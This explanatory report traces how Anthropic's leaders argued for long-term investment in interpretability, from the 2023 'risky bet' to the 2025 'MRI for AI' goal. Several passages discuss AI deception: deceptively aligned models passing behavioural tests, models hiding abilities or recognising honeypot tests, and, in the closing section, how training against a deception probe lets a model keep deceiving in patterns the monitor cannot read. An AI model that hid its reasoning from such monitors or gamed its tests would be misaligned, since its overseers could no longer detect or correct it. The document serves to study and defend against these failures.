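# How Anthropic's leaders have publicly justified long-term investment in interpretability

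## What interpretability is, who has spoken for it, and what makes a claim testable

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside a neural network to find out how it produces its outputs. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, has funded this research since its founding, and its leaders have publicly given several reasons for doing so. The company called the work a "big, risky bet" in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of its strategy. In 2025 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, set a goal for the work to reach by 2027 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, a member of the interpretability team, announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work that would be useful sooner. Judging these statements requires some knowledge of the research and a way to tell which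 claims events could prove false.

### Why a trained network is opaque

Amodei contrasts language models with ordinary software, which does something, such as giving a video game character a line or letting a delivery app's customer tip the driver, because somebody wrote code for it. Nobody writes the steps a language model follows to summarise a financial document. Its developers choose an architecture, a body of training text and a learning algorithm. The algorithm then gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to bring the model's outputs closer to what the training rewards. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, often says that people grow these systems more than they build them. Developers set the conditions for training but cannot predict the exact structure that results.

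The network's developer has every weight and can record the activity of every neuron (a small unit that combines numbers from other units and passes on a number of its own). But the developer does not have an explanation of what these numbers do. Without one, people fall back on behavioural testing, in which they judge the model by its outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. These tests show how the model behaves on the inputs that somebody thought to try.

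Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Anthropic has mainly backed this kind of interpretability, and "interpretability" refers to it from here on. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, in a passage that the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) quotes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Elhage's team hoped it would help explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in future models.

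### Neurons, features and circuits

Researchers first tried to read networks one neuron at a time. In vision models, between 2014 and 2020, this partly worked. They found a neuron that responded to wheels and another that responded to cars, and traced how the car neuron became active when wheel neurons were active in the lower part of the object. Language models were harder. Amodei recounts that Anthropic's team soon found mechanisms for copying and for matching sequential patterns, along with some neurons that had a clear meaning. But the vast majority of neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

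The team's explanation was superposition. A network that gave each concept its own neuron could hold only as many concepts as it has neurons, so training leads it to spread each concept over several neurons and to use each neuron for several concepts. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten in September 2026, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", while neuron 1 alone means nothing in particular. Using pairs greatly increases capacity, since 512 neurons form 130,816 different pairs. In real networks, a concept instead corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of stronger and weaker activity across a whole layer of neurons, and several such patterns can be present at once.

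A feature is a pattern of this sort that people can recognise as a concept. To find features, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. Let x be the list of activations in one layer of the model. The autoencoder learns to write x as a sum,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each d is a direction and each f is a number for how active that direction is at the moment. The number of directions, m, is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Training pushes the autoencoder in two ways: the sum has to reproduce x closely, and a penalty on the f values drives most of them to zero. The penalty matters because without it the autoencoder could reproduce x perfectly with a mixture as unreadable as the original neurons. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a given direction and name the concept, or have another AI system do the naming.

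In October 2023 the team listed a paper on its publication page, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that applied the method to a single-layer language model. By April 2025, according to Amodei, the team had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Features can be quite subtle, such as one he cites for "genres of music that express discontent". He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the team had found about 3% of Sonnet's at most. Researchers can also turn features up and down. When the team amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

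A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out a step of the computation. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" "Dallas" activates a Dallas feature. A circuit for "located within" then causes the Dallas feature to activate a Texas feature, and another circuit combines Texas with "capital" to activate Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so someone who saw only the output could not tell whether the model had gone through Texas or had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The model would behave differently on other questions depending on which it had done.

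Researchers can test whether an intermediate step affects a model's answer by altering that step. Astral Codex Ten describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers asked a model for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. When they replaced its internal representation of France with that of China, the model answered "yuan". Tracing circuits was slow, though. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that the team had found only a small number, by hand, out of what he expected to be millions.

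The method has had disappointments. The same Astral Codex Ten account, a lay summary by a psychiatrist keeping notes for his own reference, reports that by 2024 and 2025 different teams had drawn different maps of the same model, and that a feature researchers took to mean "God" could become active on vaguely awe-inspiring text or on text with no visible connection to religion. Sparse autoencoders are still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal notes from June, still describes them as a valuable tool. Researchers now also use linear probes and activation verbalisers. A linear probe is a single direction, computed from examples of one concept, that researchers use to check whether the model's current activity points that way. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. Its descriptions are easy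 to read, but they are sometimes guesses, and the verbaliser is itself a black box.

Superposition itself is disputed. In autumn 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for it. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimated that roughly 90% of the units he examined have one main function. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, judged the work solid and important but overstated in places, and collected reactions ranging from euphoric to indifferent. testingthewaters added that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the finding applies to their unpublished architectures. If it does, some of the difficulty that Anthropic's leaders described in 2023 and 2025 came from the researchers' tools and early test models rather than from the nature of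 networks.

### Who speaks for Anthropic

Most of the public argument comes from Amodei, who writes essays on his own website. The essays are personal in tone, but he often writes "we" and announces company aims in them, so readers cannot always tell his opinions from company policy. After the 2025 essay, he published three more in 2026. He returned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, then argued for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Interpretability is a smaller theme in the call for slower progress. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists it as one of four priorities for the extra time a slower pace would allow, along with operational excellence, alignment, and testing.

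Olah counts as a leader both as a co-founder and as the founder of the research programme. He worked on interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI, which he and Amodei left to start Anthropic, and he commented on drafts of Amodei's 2025 essay. Other co-founders count where they have spoken about interpretability. According to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026), Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, with duties in technical research, model evaluation and risk reduction, and Sam McCandlish prepares ever larger models. Neither job involves running the interpretability team, so being a co-founder does not by itself make someone an authority on what the team can do.

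The company also speaks through official documents, including the 2023 strategy statement, the system cards that describe the tests of each new model, and the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which has tied safety measures to model capabilities since September 2023. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also kept a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. When it meets a goal or changes one substantially, it moves the old version to an archive, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

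Members of the interpretability team know the work best, but they do not set company policy. Lindsey's update describes the team's priorities, and the June notes ask readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. This report labels such statements "team member."

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic, company document | Mechanistic interpretability is a "big, risky bet" |
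| April 2025 | Amodei, chief executive | The aim is an "MRI for AI", with a detection goal for 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei, chief executive | Humanity needs a plan to meet the risks of powerful AI |
| 19 February 2026 | Anthropic, company document | Safety goals receive public target dates |
| September 2026 | Amodei, chief executive | Capabilities should advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up |
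| November 2026 | Amodei, chief executive | Loss of control depends partly on "how well we can look inside" a model |
| 3 December 2026 | Lindsey, team member | Priorities have moved to work with impact now or within 6 to 18 months |

### Five questions to put to a claim

A claim is testable if its author answers five questions before the result is in:

1. What does the test measure?
2. What level counts as success?
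3. By what date?
4. On what public evidence?
5. Who decides?

This standard comes from this report, and Anthropic never agreed to meet it. A statement that leaves some of the questions open may still be sincere or true, but it is harder to disprove.

Whether a claim can be tested also depends on whether it is a forecast or a goal. A forecast is about what will happen. In 2025 Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035. If no such tool exists by 2035, the forecast will have failed, although he gave no probability and even a strong bet can lose. A goal, such as the one for 2027, is what an organisation is trying to achieve. People can miss a goal that they pursued honestly and well. They can also reword or withdraw it before the date, so there may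 never be a clear miss.

A commitment concerns the speaker's own conduct. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with the kind of access that employees have, and in November Amodei reported that it had begun to work with them. A company breaks a commitment when it could do what it promised and does not, regardless of the state of the science. A reason for funding is an argument and usually has no date. The 2023 case, for instance, relied on the hope that interpretability could expose a model that was only feigning good behavior in tests. Such an argument fails if a premise is false or if a cheaper method would do the same job. Whether Anthropic meets its 2027 goal or keeps its funding promises therefore does not settle whether its reasons for funding the work were good.

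Suppose a company announces, "Interpretability will make advanced AI much safer in the coming years." This is worded as a forecast but leaves all five questions unanswered. "Safer" could mean fewer harmful outputs, fewer deceptive models or better-informed engineers, and "the coming years" has no end date. If a model later caused harm, the company could reply that things would have been worse without interpretability.

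Suppose it announces this instead: "By 31 December 2028 our team will examine 200 copies of our current model, 100 of which an outside institute has secretly trained to deceive users. Using only internal activations, the team will flag at least 90 of the altered copies and at most 5 of the others. The institute will hold the answer key, score the results and publish them." Every question now has an answer. The level needs both numbers, because a team could catch every deceptive copy by flagging all 200. Replacing "will" with "aims to" would make the statement a goal, and adding "we will release no new model until" would make it a commitment.

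Even complete success on this test would leave a lot unresolved. Suppose the error rates stayed the same but only one model in a hundred was deceptive. Out of 10,000 models, the team would flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. Deception that an institute trains into a model on purpose may also leave different internal traces from deception that arises by itself, so a claim could be testable and still be about the wrong kind of deception.

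Anthropic has published goals of nearly this precision. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. The target date was 1 January 2027, the evidence was to be a report comparing the two sets of findings, and the company described its confidence as "moderate". Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bug bounties run between April and September. Four of the five questions have fairly clear answers here. The answer to the fifth is less comfortable, because Anthropic both set the goal and decided that it had met it.

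## The 2023 argument: a risky bet for worlds in which alignment is hard

In its strategy statement of March 2023, Anthropic did not present interpretability as its main plan for safety. It listed the work alongside several other lines of research, such as ways to supervise models that outperform their supervisors and ways to reward a model for how it works rather than for what it achieves. Interpretability earned its place through an argument about evidence. Anthropic did not number the steps, but they run roughly like this:

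1. Nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe.
2. If it is extremely hard, it may still look easy until very powerful systems exist.
3. A model that passes every behavioural test may therefore be aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended, or it may be deceptively aligned and only playing along.
4. Interpretability might tell these two cases apart, and other methods almost certainly cannot.
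5. Interpretability is therefore worth funding even though it may fail.

The argument also depends on powerful AI being close enough to worry about. Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level systems within ten years at more than 10%, and admitted that the estimate relied partly on intuition. A short timetable makes safety research more urgent but leaves a slow research programme less time to finish.

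### What interpretability would do in each scenario

Anthropic divided the possible difficulty of AI safety, from very easy to impossible, into three ranges. In optimistic scenarios, the techniques of 2023 are already largely sufficient. These included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's own method, in which a model does much of the rating itself using written principles. Misuse and economic upheaval could still do harm in these scenarios, but catastrophe from a failure of safety techniques would be very unlikely. Interpretability would help show that the systems are safe, but they would be safe without it.

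In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, and a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the ones Anthropic called "medium-easy", developers can make a lot of progress by improving techniques like Constitutional AI. In "medium-hard" ones, succeeding at mechanistic interpretability "seems like our best bet". Anthropic reasoned that if researchers can reliably detect bad behaviour, even in situations nobody has tested, they have a better chance of finding training methods that do not produce it.

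In pessimistic scenarios, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Interpretability could not make a model safe in these scenarios, but it could provide evidence that safety techniques do not work. Anthropic would use that evidence to "sound the alarm" and persuade the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous systems. The company also allowed for "near-pessimistic" worlds, where the right response might be to halt AI progress while safety research continues.

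The bet covers "medium-hard" worlds as much as pessimistic ones, and the two call for different research results. In a pessimistic world, a team could warn governments and rival companies with one finding about one model, if it were clear enough to convince them. Making a medium-hard world safe requires a tool that works on many models and helps developers choose between training methods. A research programme could produce the convincing finding without coming close to building that tool.

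### How likely Anthropic thought each scenario was

The statement gave no probabilities. After Anthropic shared it on LessWrong, a web forum with many readers who follow AI risk, one reader asked for some. Olah answered that he would not want to give an official distribution, but that views within the company, which varied widely, averaged out to something close to "a uniform prior over possibilities". A uniform prior treats every possibility as equally likely before any evidence is considered, and Olah thought there was almost no evidence so far. He added that a roughly 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying", and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario.

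The 33% rests on an assumption, not a measurement. Spreading probability evenly over a line gives each of the three scenarios a third only if they cover equal lengths of it, and Anthropic never said where one scenario ends and the next begins.

Olah wrote that Anthropic's research was then "in some ways more invested in optimistic scenarios", which was surprising given how the company usually described its worries. He gave three reasons. First, work on worlds where alignment is relatively easy could bring a large gain with little effort, for example by raising the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%. Second, researchers learned a lot by trying the obvious techniques first, which a colleague described as trying the dumbest way to solve alignment, then the second dumbest, and so on. Third, in many pessimistic scenarios the easy techniques appear to work and then fail, and researchers need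 to have those techniques before they can study such failures experimentally.

Olah said that Anthropic had, by contrast, deliberately aimed interpretability at gaps in its portfolio for pessimistic scenarios, and he called it a high-risk, high-reward bet that "may very well not succeed in time to matter". The main goal in those scenarios was simply to recognise them and to convince others. His LessWrong reply therefore presents interpretability more as insurance against alignment being hard than the company's statement does. The two are compatible, since a tool that exposes deception would be useful in both medium-hard and pessimistic worlds, but the reply omits the company's claim about the medium-hard ones.

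### Why good test results might reassure nobody

Anthropic argued that people may struggle to judge systems more capable than themselves, comparing the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can rarely spot a grandmaster's. Deceptive alignment makes judging even harder because the model is then working against the examiner. Some tests, called honeypots, try to tempt a model into misbehaving by making it seem that it could get away with it. A model that recognizes the test will behave well, just like a model that has no wish to misbehave.

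Oddly, good test results could make the intermediate scenario less likely without helping to distinguish the optimistic scenario from the pessimistic one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the three scenarios start out equally likely. Models always pass the hardest tests in the optimistic scenario because they are aligned, and in the pessimistic scenario because they are excellent deceivers. In the intermediate scenario, where the problems are real but often visible, models pass half the time. After a pass, the probabilities become 40% optimistic, 20% intermediate and 40% pessimistic.

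Anthropic wrote that if its work on supervision and on rewarding good processes went well, it expected to produce models that appeared aligned even on very hard tests. It said this could mean either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic, and that telling them apart seemed "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

The argument holds if a deceptive model is good enough to pass every test, but it is less clear that such a model would appear without warning. A LessWrong reader asked whether a dangerous ability such as deception might appear so suddenly that experiments on slightly weaker models would not reveal it. An Anthropic employee replied that abrupt changes were very possible, but that the staff tended to expect "a bit of continuity". Even the abrupt changes they had seen between models of different sizes usually took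 something like a tenfold increase in computing power. The employee claimed no confidence in this expectation and would not rule out a very sudden jump. If deception does develop gradually, models will go through a period of deceiving clumsily, when ordinary tests can catch them.

The comparison with other methods is weaker still, because Anthropic offered little support for "nearly impossible" and Olah himself described other approaches in his LessWrong reply. A model might try to deceive before it is good at it, so researchers could watch smaller models, or large ones early in training. They could check the scores a model gives to possible next words for hints of deception, before deception becomes its likely behaviour. They could also deliberately give a weak model less supervision, see whether misalignment develops, and study how this changes with more capable models and different amounts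 of supervision. Anthropic was also trying to trace outputs back to the training data, which might show whether a model that sounds like a deceptive AI is only repeating text it was trained on.

None of these methods had a proven record, and a sufficiently capable deceiver might get past them all. But because they existed, "nearly impossible" looks like a judgement by people who had chosen a different method, not a finding. If one of the methods worked, interpretability would have to compete with it on cost and reliability.

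### What an internal test would add

Suppose a model is equally likely to be aligned or deceptively aligned, and would pass every behavioural test either way. The probability that it is deceptive then stays at 50%, no matter how many tests it passes or how clever they are.

Now add an imperfect internal test. It flags 60% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. The probability that a flagged model is deceptive is

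(0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.92,

and the probability that an unflagged model is deceptive is

(0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30.

Counting models gives the same answer. Of 200 models, half of them deceptive, the test flags 60 deceptive ones and 5 aligned ones, so 60 of the 65 flags are correct. Of the 135 models it doesn't flag, 40 are deceptive.

This is the best case for the 2023 argument. A test that misses two in five deceptive models is still more useful than any number of behavioural tests that miss them all, and if it flagged a model, that would be a serious reason not to release it. But passing the test would offer little reassurance, because the model would still have a 30% chance of being deceptive, and few developers would want to release a powerful system with that much risk. To reduce that chance to 1% with the same rate of false alarms, the test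 would have to catch about 99% of deceptive models.

A second internal test helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If they are, and the error rates are the same, two clear results lower the probability of deception to about 15%. If both tests miss a model for the same reason, for instance because neither tool can find the relevant feature, the probability stays near 30%.

If deception were rarer to begin with, a flagged model would be less likely to be deceptive, as in the earlier example of 10,000 models, and so would a model that passed the test. If one model in ten were deceptive, passing would lower the probability that a model was deceptive from 10% to between 4% and 5%. All these error rates are made up. Anthropic offered none in 2023, so its argument showed that an internal test could be valuable, but not that anyone could build one.

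### From code review to strong guarantees

Anthropic hoped that interpretability would eventually allow something like a "code review", in which programmers check one another's code for faults. Researchers would audit a model and either find something unsafe or provide "strong guarantees of safety". A guarantee is harder to provide because it has to cover everything the model could do, whereas finding one bad circuit is enough to show that a model is unsafe.

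Ten days earlier, in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) had added detail to the comparison Elhage's team made in 2021 between a neural network and a compiled program. He compared features to the variables in the missing source code, a layer's activity to the program's state, and the architecture to the processor.

He expected it to be very hard to recover that code. He guessed that reverse-engineering any interesting network was probably harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with no prior knowledge of it. Still, he objected to people who treated interpretability as either trivial or impossible. Biologists have not stopped studying cells just because cells are complicated. He also knew that some of his audience would doubt the whole field, since a longtime colleague had once told him matter-of-factly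 that all interpretability research was "bullshit".

He could point to some results. His team had studied the curve-detecting neurons in a vision model closely enough to write a replacement for the whole circuit from scratch. In language models, researchers had found induction heads, components that look for an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what came next. These seem to drive much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it. Anthropic cited the same line of work as a sign that the problem was more tractable than it might seem. The results support the idea that people can understand parts of a network, but they provide much less evidence about whether anyone can understand enough of one to rule out a behaviour.

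Safety researchers would most like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do some harmful thing, in any situation it could be in. Olah's best guess at how to establish this was to show that the model contains no feature that would take part in doing it. This requires a complete list of features, because a missing feature could be active only once in a billion words and still change the model's behaviour completely when it is. Superposition makes the list hard to complete. Olah said he was "very worried" about superposition and more optimistic about the other big obstacle, the size of the models. He thought the value of the work for safety depended on whether researchers could solve superposition.

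In May, Olah (2023) returned to the same aim in *Interpretability Dreams*, calling it a "north star" with "a significant chance of not working". He explained that machine learning normally deals with average performance over some range of inputs, whereas safety depends on the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. He thought it might help slightly that only "deliberate" failures matter here, but he did not know how to define them formally.

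The essay also explains why the team worked upwards from tiny circuits instead of starting with the question people care about most. Researchers who look for something specific in a network can wrongly conclude that they have found it. Olah's example is a vision model in which one layer detects dogs' snouts, fur and eyes, and the next combines them into a dog's head. A probe for dog heads will already succeed in the earlier layer, because snouts and fur predict a head so well. By the same reasoning, a probe for deception could respond to something that usually accompanies deception, and then fail on a model that deceives in a different way. Researchers who understand the small parts can check larger claims against them.

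The remaining problem is size. Features often come in families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, and Olah hoped this organisation would make millions of them manageable. If the same features recur in different models, work on one model would carry over to the next. Failing that, AI systems might do the analysis. Olah took this option seriously but was uneasy about it, because people would be trusting one AI to audit another. There might be ways around this problem, but he thought many of them would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods. In the example of the 200 models, this is the case where the second test makes the same mistakes as the first.

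Olah also gave a reason for the research that does not depend on how hard alignment is. He believed that neural networks contain something "deeply beautiful" and would be worth studying even in a world with less pressing safety concerns. In February he had called this belief "only perhaps semi-rational" and said that it motivated him most. That is reason enough for a scientist, but it does little to explain why a company founded on worries about safety should fund the work. He also argued that in a field this young, researchers would probably learn more by following their own tastes than by reasoning backwards from safety goals. If he was right, safety targets with deadlines could have done harm in 2023, and the team's turn to nearer-term work in December 2026 came from a different view of how to run the research.

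### Objections on LessWrong, and how Anthropic answered them

In the LessWrong thread on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader objected that building ever larger models could be sensible in an optimistic world but reckless in a pessimistic one. Anthropic's own research had shown that models could barely do three-digit addition until a slight increase in size made their accuracy jump to 80%. The reader argued that if nobody could predict arithmetic, nobody could predict dangerous abilities either, so the prudent course was to stop scaling and find out exactly how new abilities had emerged between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. The reader granted that a uniform prior, which treats every scenario as equally likely, could be a way to take everyone's opinion seriously, but said that, less charitably, it left Anthropic enough "wiggle room" to conclude that scaling is good whatever anyone says,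 since the company can always appeal to a different possible world.

Nobody from Anthropic answered this comment in the thread. The closest thing to a reply is in the statement itself, where Anthropic explained why it works with the largest models. It said that many serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how methods behave as models grow. It also said that if large models turn out to be dangerous, the evidence will have to come from large models. The company planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and the RSP followed in September. These are reasons for somebody to study large models, but they do not answer the critic's question of why Anthropic should build the next one before it understood the last.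 A reader who returned to the thread in 2026 called the proposed study "a sad missed opportunity", saying that recent gains in ability had become too fuzzy to investigate in that way.

The objection weakens the case for scaling more than the case for interpretability. Interpretability is somewhat useful in all three scenarios, so its value does not depend much on their exact probabilities. The case for scaling is more sensitive to them. For example, building frontier models might raise the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points in a third of possible worlds and, by speeding up a race, lower it by ten points in another third. The two effects would cancel, and a small change to any of these numbers would decide whether the company should go ahead. Anthropic published no such numbers. Another commenter added that organisations that happen to be too optimistic about alignment will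 be the most willing to take the risk, so the decision to scale may tend to be made by those who are most mistaken.

The two cases are connected, however. In a footnote to its statement, Anthropic wrote that interpretability is among the kinds of research that require a developer to build AI systems in-house, because outside access to another developer's model is not enough. That makes interpretability one of the reasons for having a frontier laboratory. The point is reasonable in the long run, since auditing a powerful model requires access to its internals. It was less persuasive in early 2023, because the most important interpretability question of that year did not need a frontier model. Olah was telling outside researchers at the time that superposition, the problem on which he thought everything depended, was "very amenable to research without access to lots of compute".

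Other readers worried that interpretability could itself speed up AI. One noted in the *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* thread that a Stanford laboratory had just published Hyena, a network design meant to rival the standard transformer with less computation, and had credited Anthropic's interpretability papers as an inspiration. Olah replied that Anthropic did not treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighed the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and had a formal review procedure for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to say in detail what the company regarded as safe. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well the procedure works.

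Another exchange was about whether looking inside a model is enough to make it safe. One reader said that none of the leading laboratories' plans seemed to address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model really adopts the aims that its training rewards. An Anthropic employee replied that interpretability research should count, although it was unclear how far it would suffice. The reader objected that "observing properties doesn't automatically get you good properties". Ethan Perez, also of Anthropic, then listed other work his team was doing on the problem, including training model organisms of deception, testing whether models know that they are in training, and checking whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it solves a task. He said it was "pretty unclear" how useful any of it would be. The reader's remark is correct, and it applies most to the medium-hard worlds.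 Detecting a problem is enough to raise an alarm, but making the model safe also requires a training method that removes the problem, and the 2023 argument includes little about how detection would lead to such a method.

A commenter on Anthropic's post also argued that examining a model after training could never provide strong guarantees, because a complex system can fail in surprising ways once it is in use. In the commenter's view, guarantees, if they were possible at all, would require constant monitoring and a theory of how the system behaves over time. No one from the company responded to this comment either. Two months later, Olah described the aim as a "vague, highly speculative idea", which concedes much of the criticism.

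### A promise to change direction

Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability "just our current direction" and promised to change course "if we see evidence that other work is more promising". The rest of the statement likewise described research plans as short-term bets that the company was ready to alter.

The promise is almost impossible to break. Anthropic did not say how it would judge which work was more promising, how much more promising the other work would have to be, or when it would make the comparison. It named no public evidence or outside judge. The company could keep funding interpretability for twenty years, or stop the next month, and truthfully say it had followed the evidence as it saw it. Anthropic also did not say how much money or how many people should go to interpretability, so outsiders could not check whether it had partly changed direction.

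The argument makes the promise harder to apply. The most natural sign that other work is more promising would be several models behaving well on very hard tests, but Anthropic said this result could mean either the best case or the worst. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore cannot treat good behaviour as a reason to stop interpretability research. Evidence against the bet would have to come from elsewhere, such as a method that needs fewer resources and catches deceptive models that behavioural tests missed, or interpretability failing to meet its own goals.

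Olah came closest to naming such a failure when he said that researchers would "surrender a great deal" if they could not deal with superposition. Superposition is a specific obstacle, but he did not say what would count as dealing with it or how many years of trying would be enough.

Another promise in the statement has the same gap. Anthropic wrote that because signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, people should always act as though they may be in one until they have "sufficient evidence" that they are not. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, treats this as a commitment and advises Anthropic's employees and recruits to regard the company as an ordinary frontier laboratory racing to build more capable models. This criticism is hard to assess because Anthropic never said what would count as sufficient evidence,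 which interpretability was supposed to help supply.

The company could have been more specific without claiming to know how the research would turn out. For example, it could have promised to move half of the interpretability team's budget to other safety research if, by March 2026, the team was no better at identifying deliberately deceptive models than colleagues using only behavioural tests.

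## The MRI comparison and the case for an independent check

Five months after Anthropic published its hope for strong guarantees of safety, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described something more modest. In an interview released on 8 August 2023, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), he compared interpretability to an X-ray and to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the scan doctors use to look at the brain and other soft tissue. He may have made the comparison earlier, in a talk or in testimony.

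### From an X-ray to an "MRI for AI"

Patel asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast what researchers would have to see inside a model to be satisfied that it was aligned. Amodei answered that nobody knew enough to say. He said the problem would be much easier with an "oracle" that could scan a model and predict what it would do in every situation, and that interpretability was the closest thing to one, although it was "not anywhere near up to the task yet". He also said, "I think we're never going to have a guarantee."

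Patel asked Amodei why knowing how a tiny network does arithmetic would reveal whether a large one wants to kill us. He compared this to economics, where specialists could study restaurants, tourism and baking in great detail and still not know whether a recession was coming. Amodei replied that he wanted to examine a model's broad features, not understand every detail. He would look for whether its internal state and plans were very different from how it presented itself, or whether too much of its computation went into destructive or manipulative ends. He said researchers can use MRI scans to identify psychopaths better than chance, and described a neuroscientist who found the pattern associated with psychopathy in his own scan.

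In November 2024, Amodei and Olah appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Amodei said future models might be clever enough to hide their abilities in tests, so developers would need to look inside a model and verify its properties in a way "not as easily corrupted as what the model says". He thought this was a better approach than containing a model with bad aims. Olah made a more modest comparison, likening sparse autoencoders to a telescope that shows more stars as it improves, while much of the network remains "dark matter" that researchers may never observe.

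Amodei set out the full medical comparison in April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described a "brain scan" with a "high probability" of finding "a wide range of issues", including tendencies to deceive or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and the model's general strengths and weaknesses. Developers would then change the model's training and scan it again, as a doctor might use an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug and check progress with another MRI. He wrote that judging a model by its conversation was a bit like trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he instead compared interpretability to neuroscience, in which researchers measure animal brains, intervene in them, and relate the measurements and interventions to behaviour.

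The scan is a more modest goal than the "code review" of 2023, which was supposed to show that a model was safe. The scan would only have a good chance of finding what is wrong. Amodei also no longer needed a complete list of features, which Olah had considered necessary for ruling out a behaviour. But the scan would also guide treatment and cover more than deliberate harm, and developers would repeat it.

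A scan that checks for more problems has more chances to miss one or raise a false alarm, which the essay does not discuss. Suppose a scan consists of ten independent checks, and each catches its own problem 95% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The scan would have only a 60% chance of finding every problem in a model that had all ten, and a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a model that had none. "High probability" could describe one check, the whole scan, or the chance of finding something when a model has several faults. Amodei gave no figure for any of these or for false alarms.

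### Why the scan must stay out of training

In footnote 8 of his essay, Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the data that developers keep hidden from a model during training and later use to measure what it has learned. If the test questions leak into the training, a high score may only mean that the model has memorised the answers. He likens the training set to methods that reward good behaviour, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may also reward a model for merely appearing aligned. Interpretability can reveal whether a model is aligned or only appears to be, but only as long as the model has not been trained to produce good interpretability results.

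Developers should therefore be "very hesitant" to train a production model directly on features or circuits, and they should not consult the scan too many times during one production run to decide how to change the training.

Direct training destroys the check quickly. Suppose a probe gives a score s that rises when a model is about to deceive, and developers add this score to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

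total loss = task loss + λs,

where λ sets how much the score matters. At every step, the training algorithm works out how a small change to each weight would affect the total and then adjusts all the weights to lower it. The model can lower s by ceasing to deceive. It can also keep deceiving while representing the deception in a pattern that the probe does not read. The formula rewards both equally, and if deception helps with the task, the second costs less because the task loss stays low. A low score then shows only that the training worked as instructed.

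In the earlier example of 200 models, a developer who withheld the 65 flagged models, 60 of them deceptive, would have 135 left, about 30% of them (40) deceptive. Suppose the developer instead trains the flagged models until they pass, and this stops 20 of the 60 deceptive ones from deceiving but leaves the other 40 deceiving in a way the test misses. All 200 models now pass. Training has reduced the number of deceptive models from 100 to 80, but a model that passes now has a 40% chance of being deceptive, compared with about 30% if the flagged models had been withheld.

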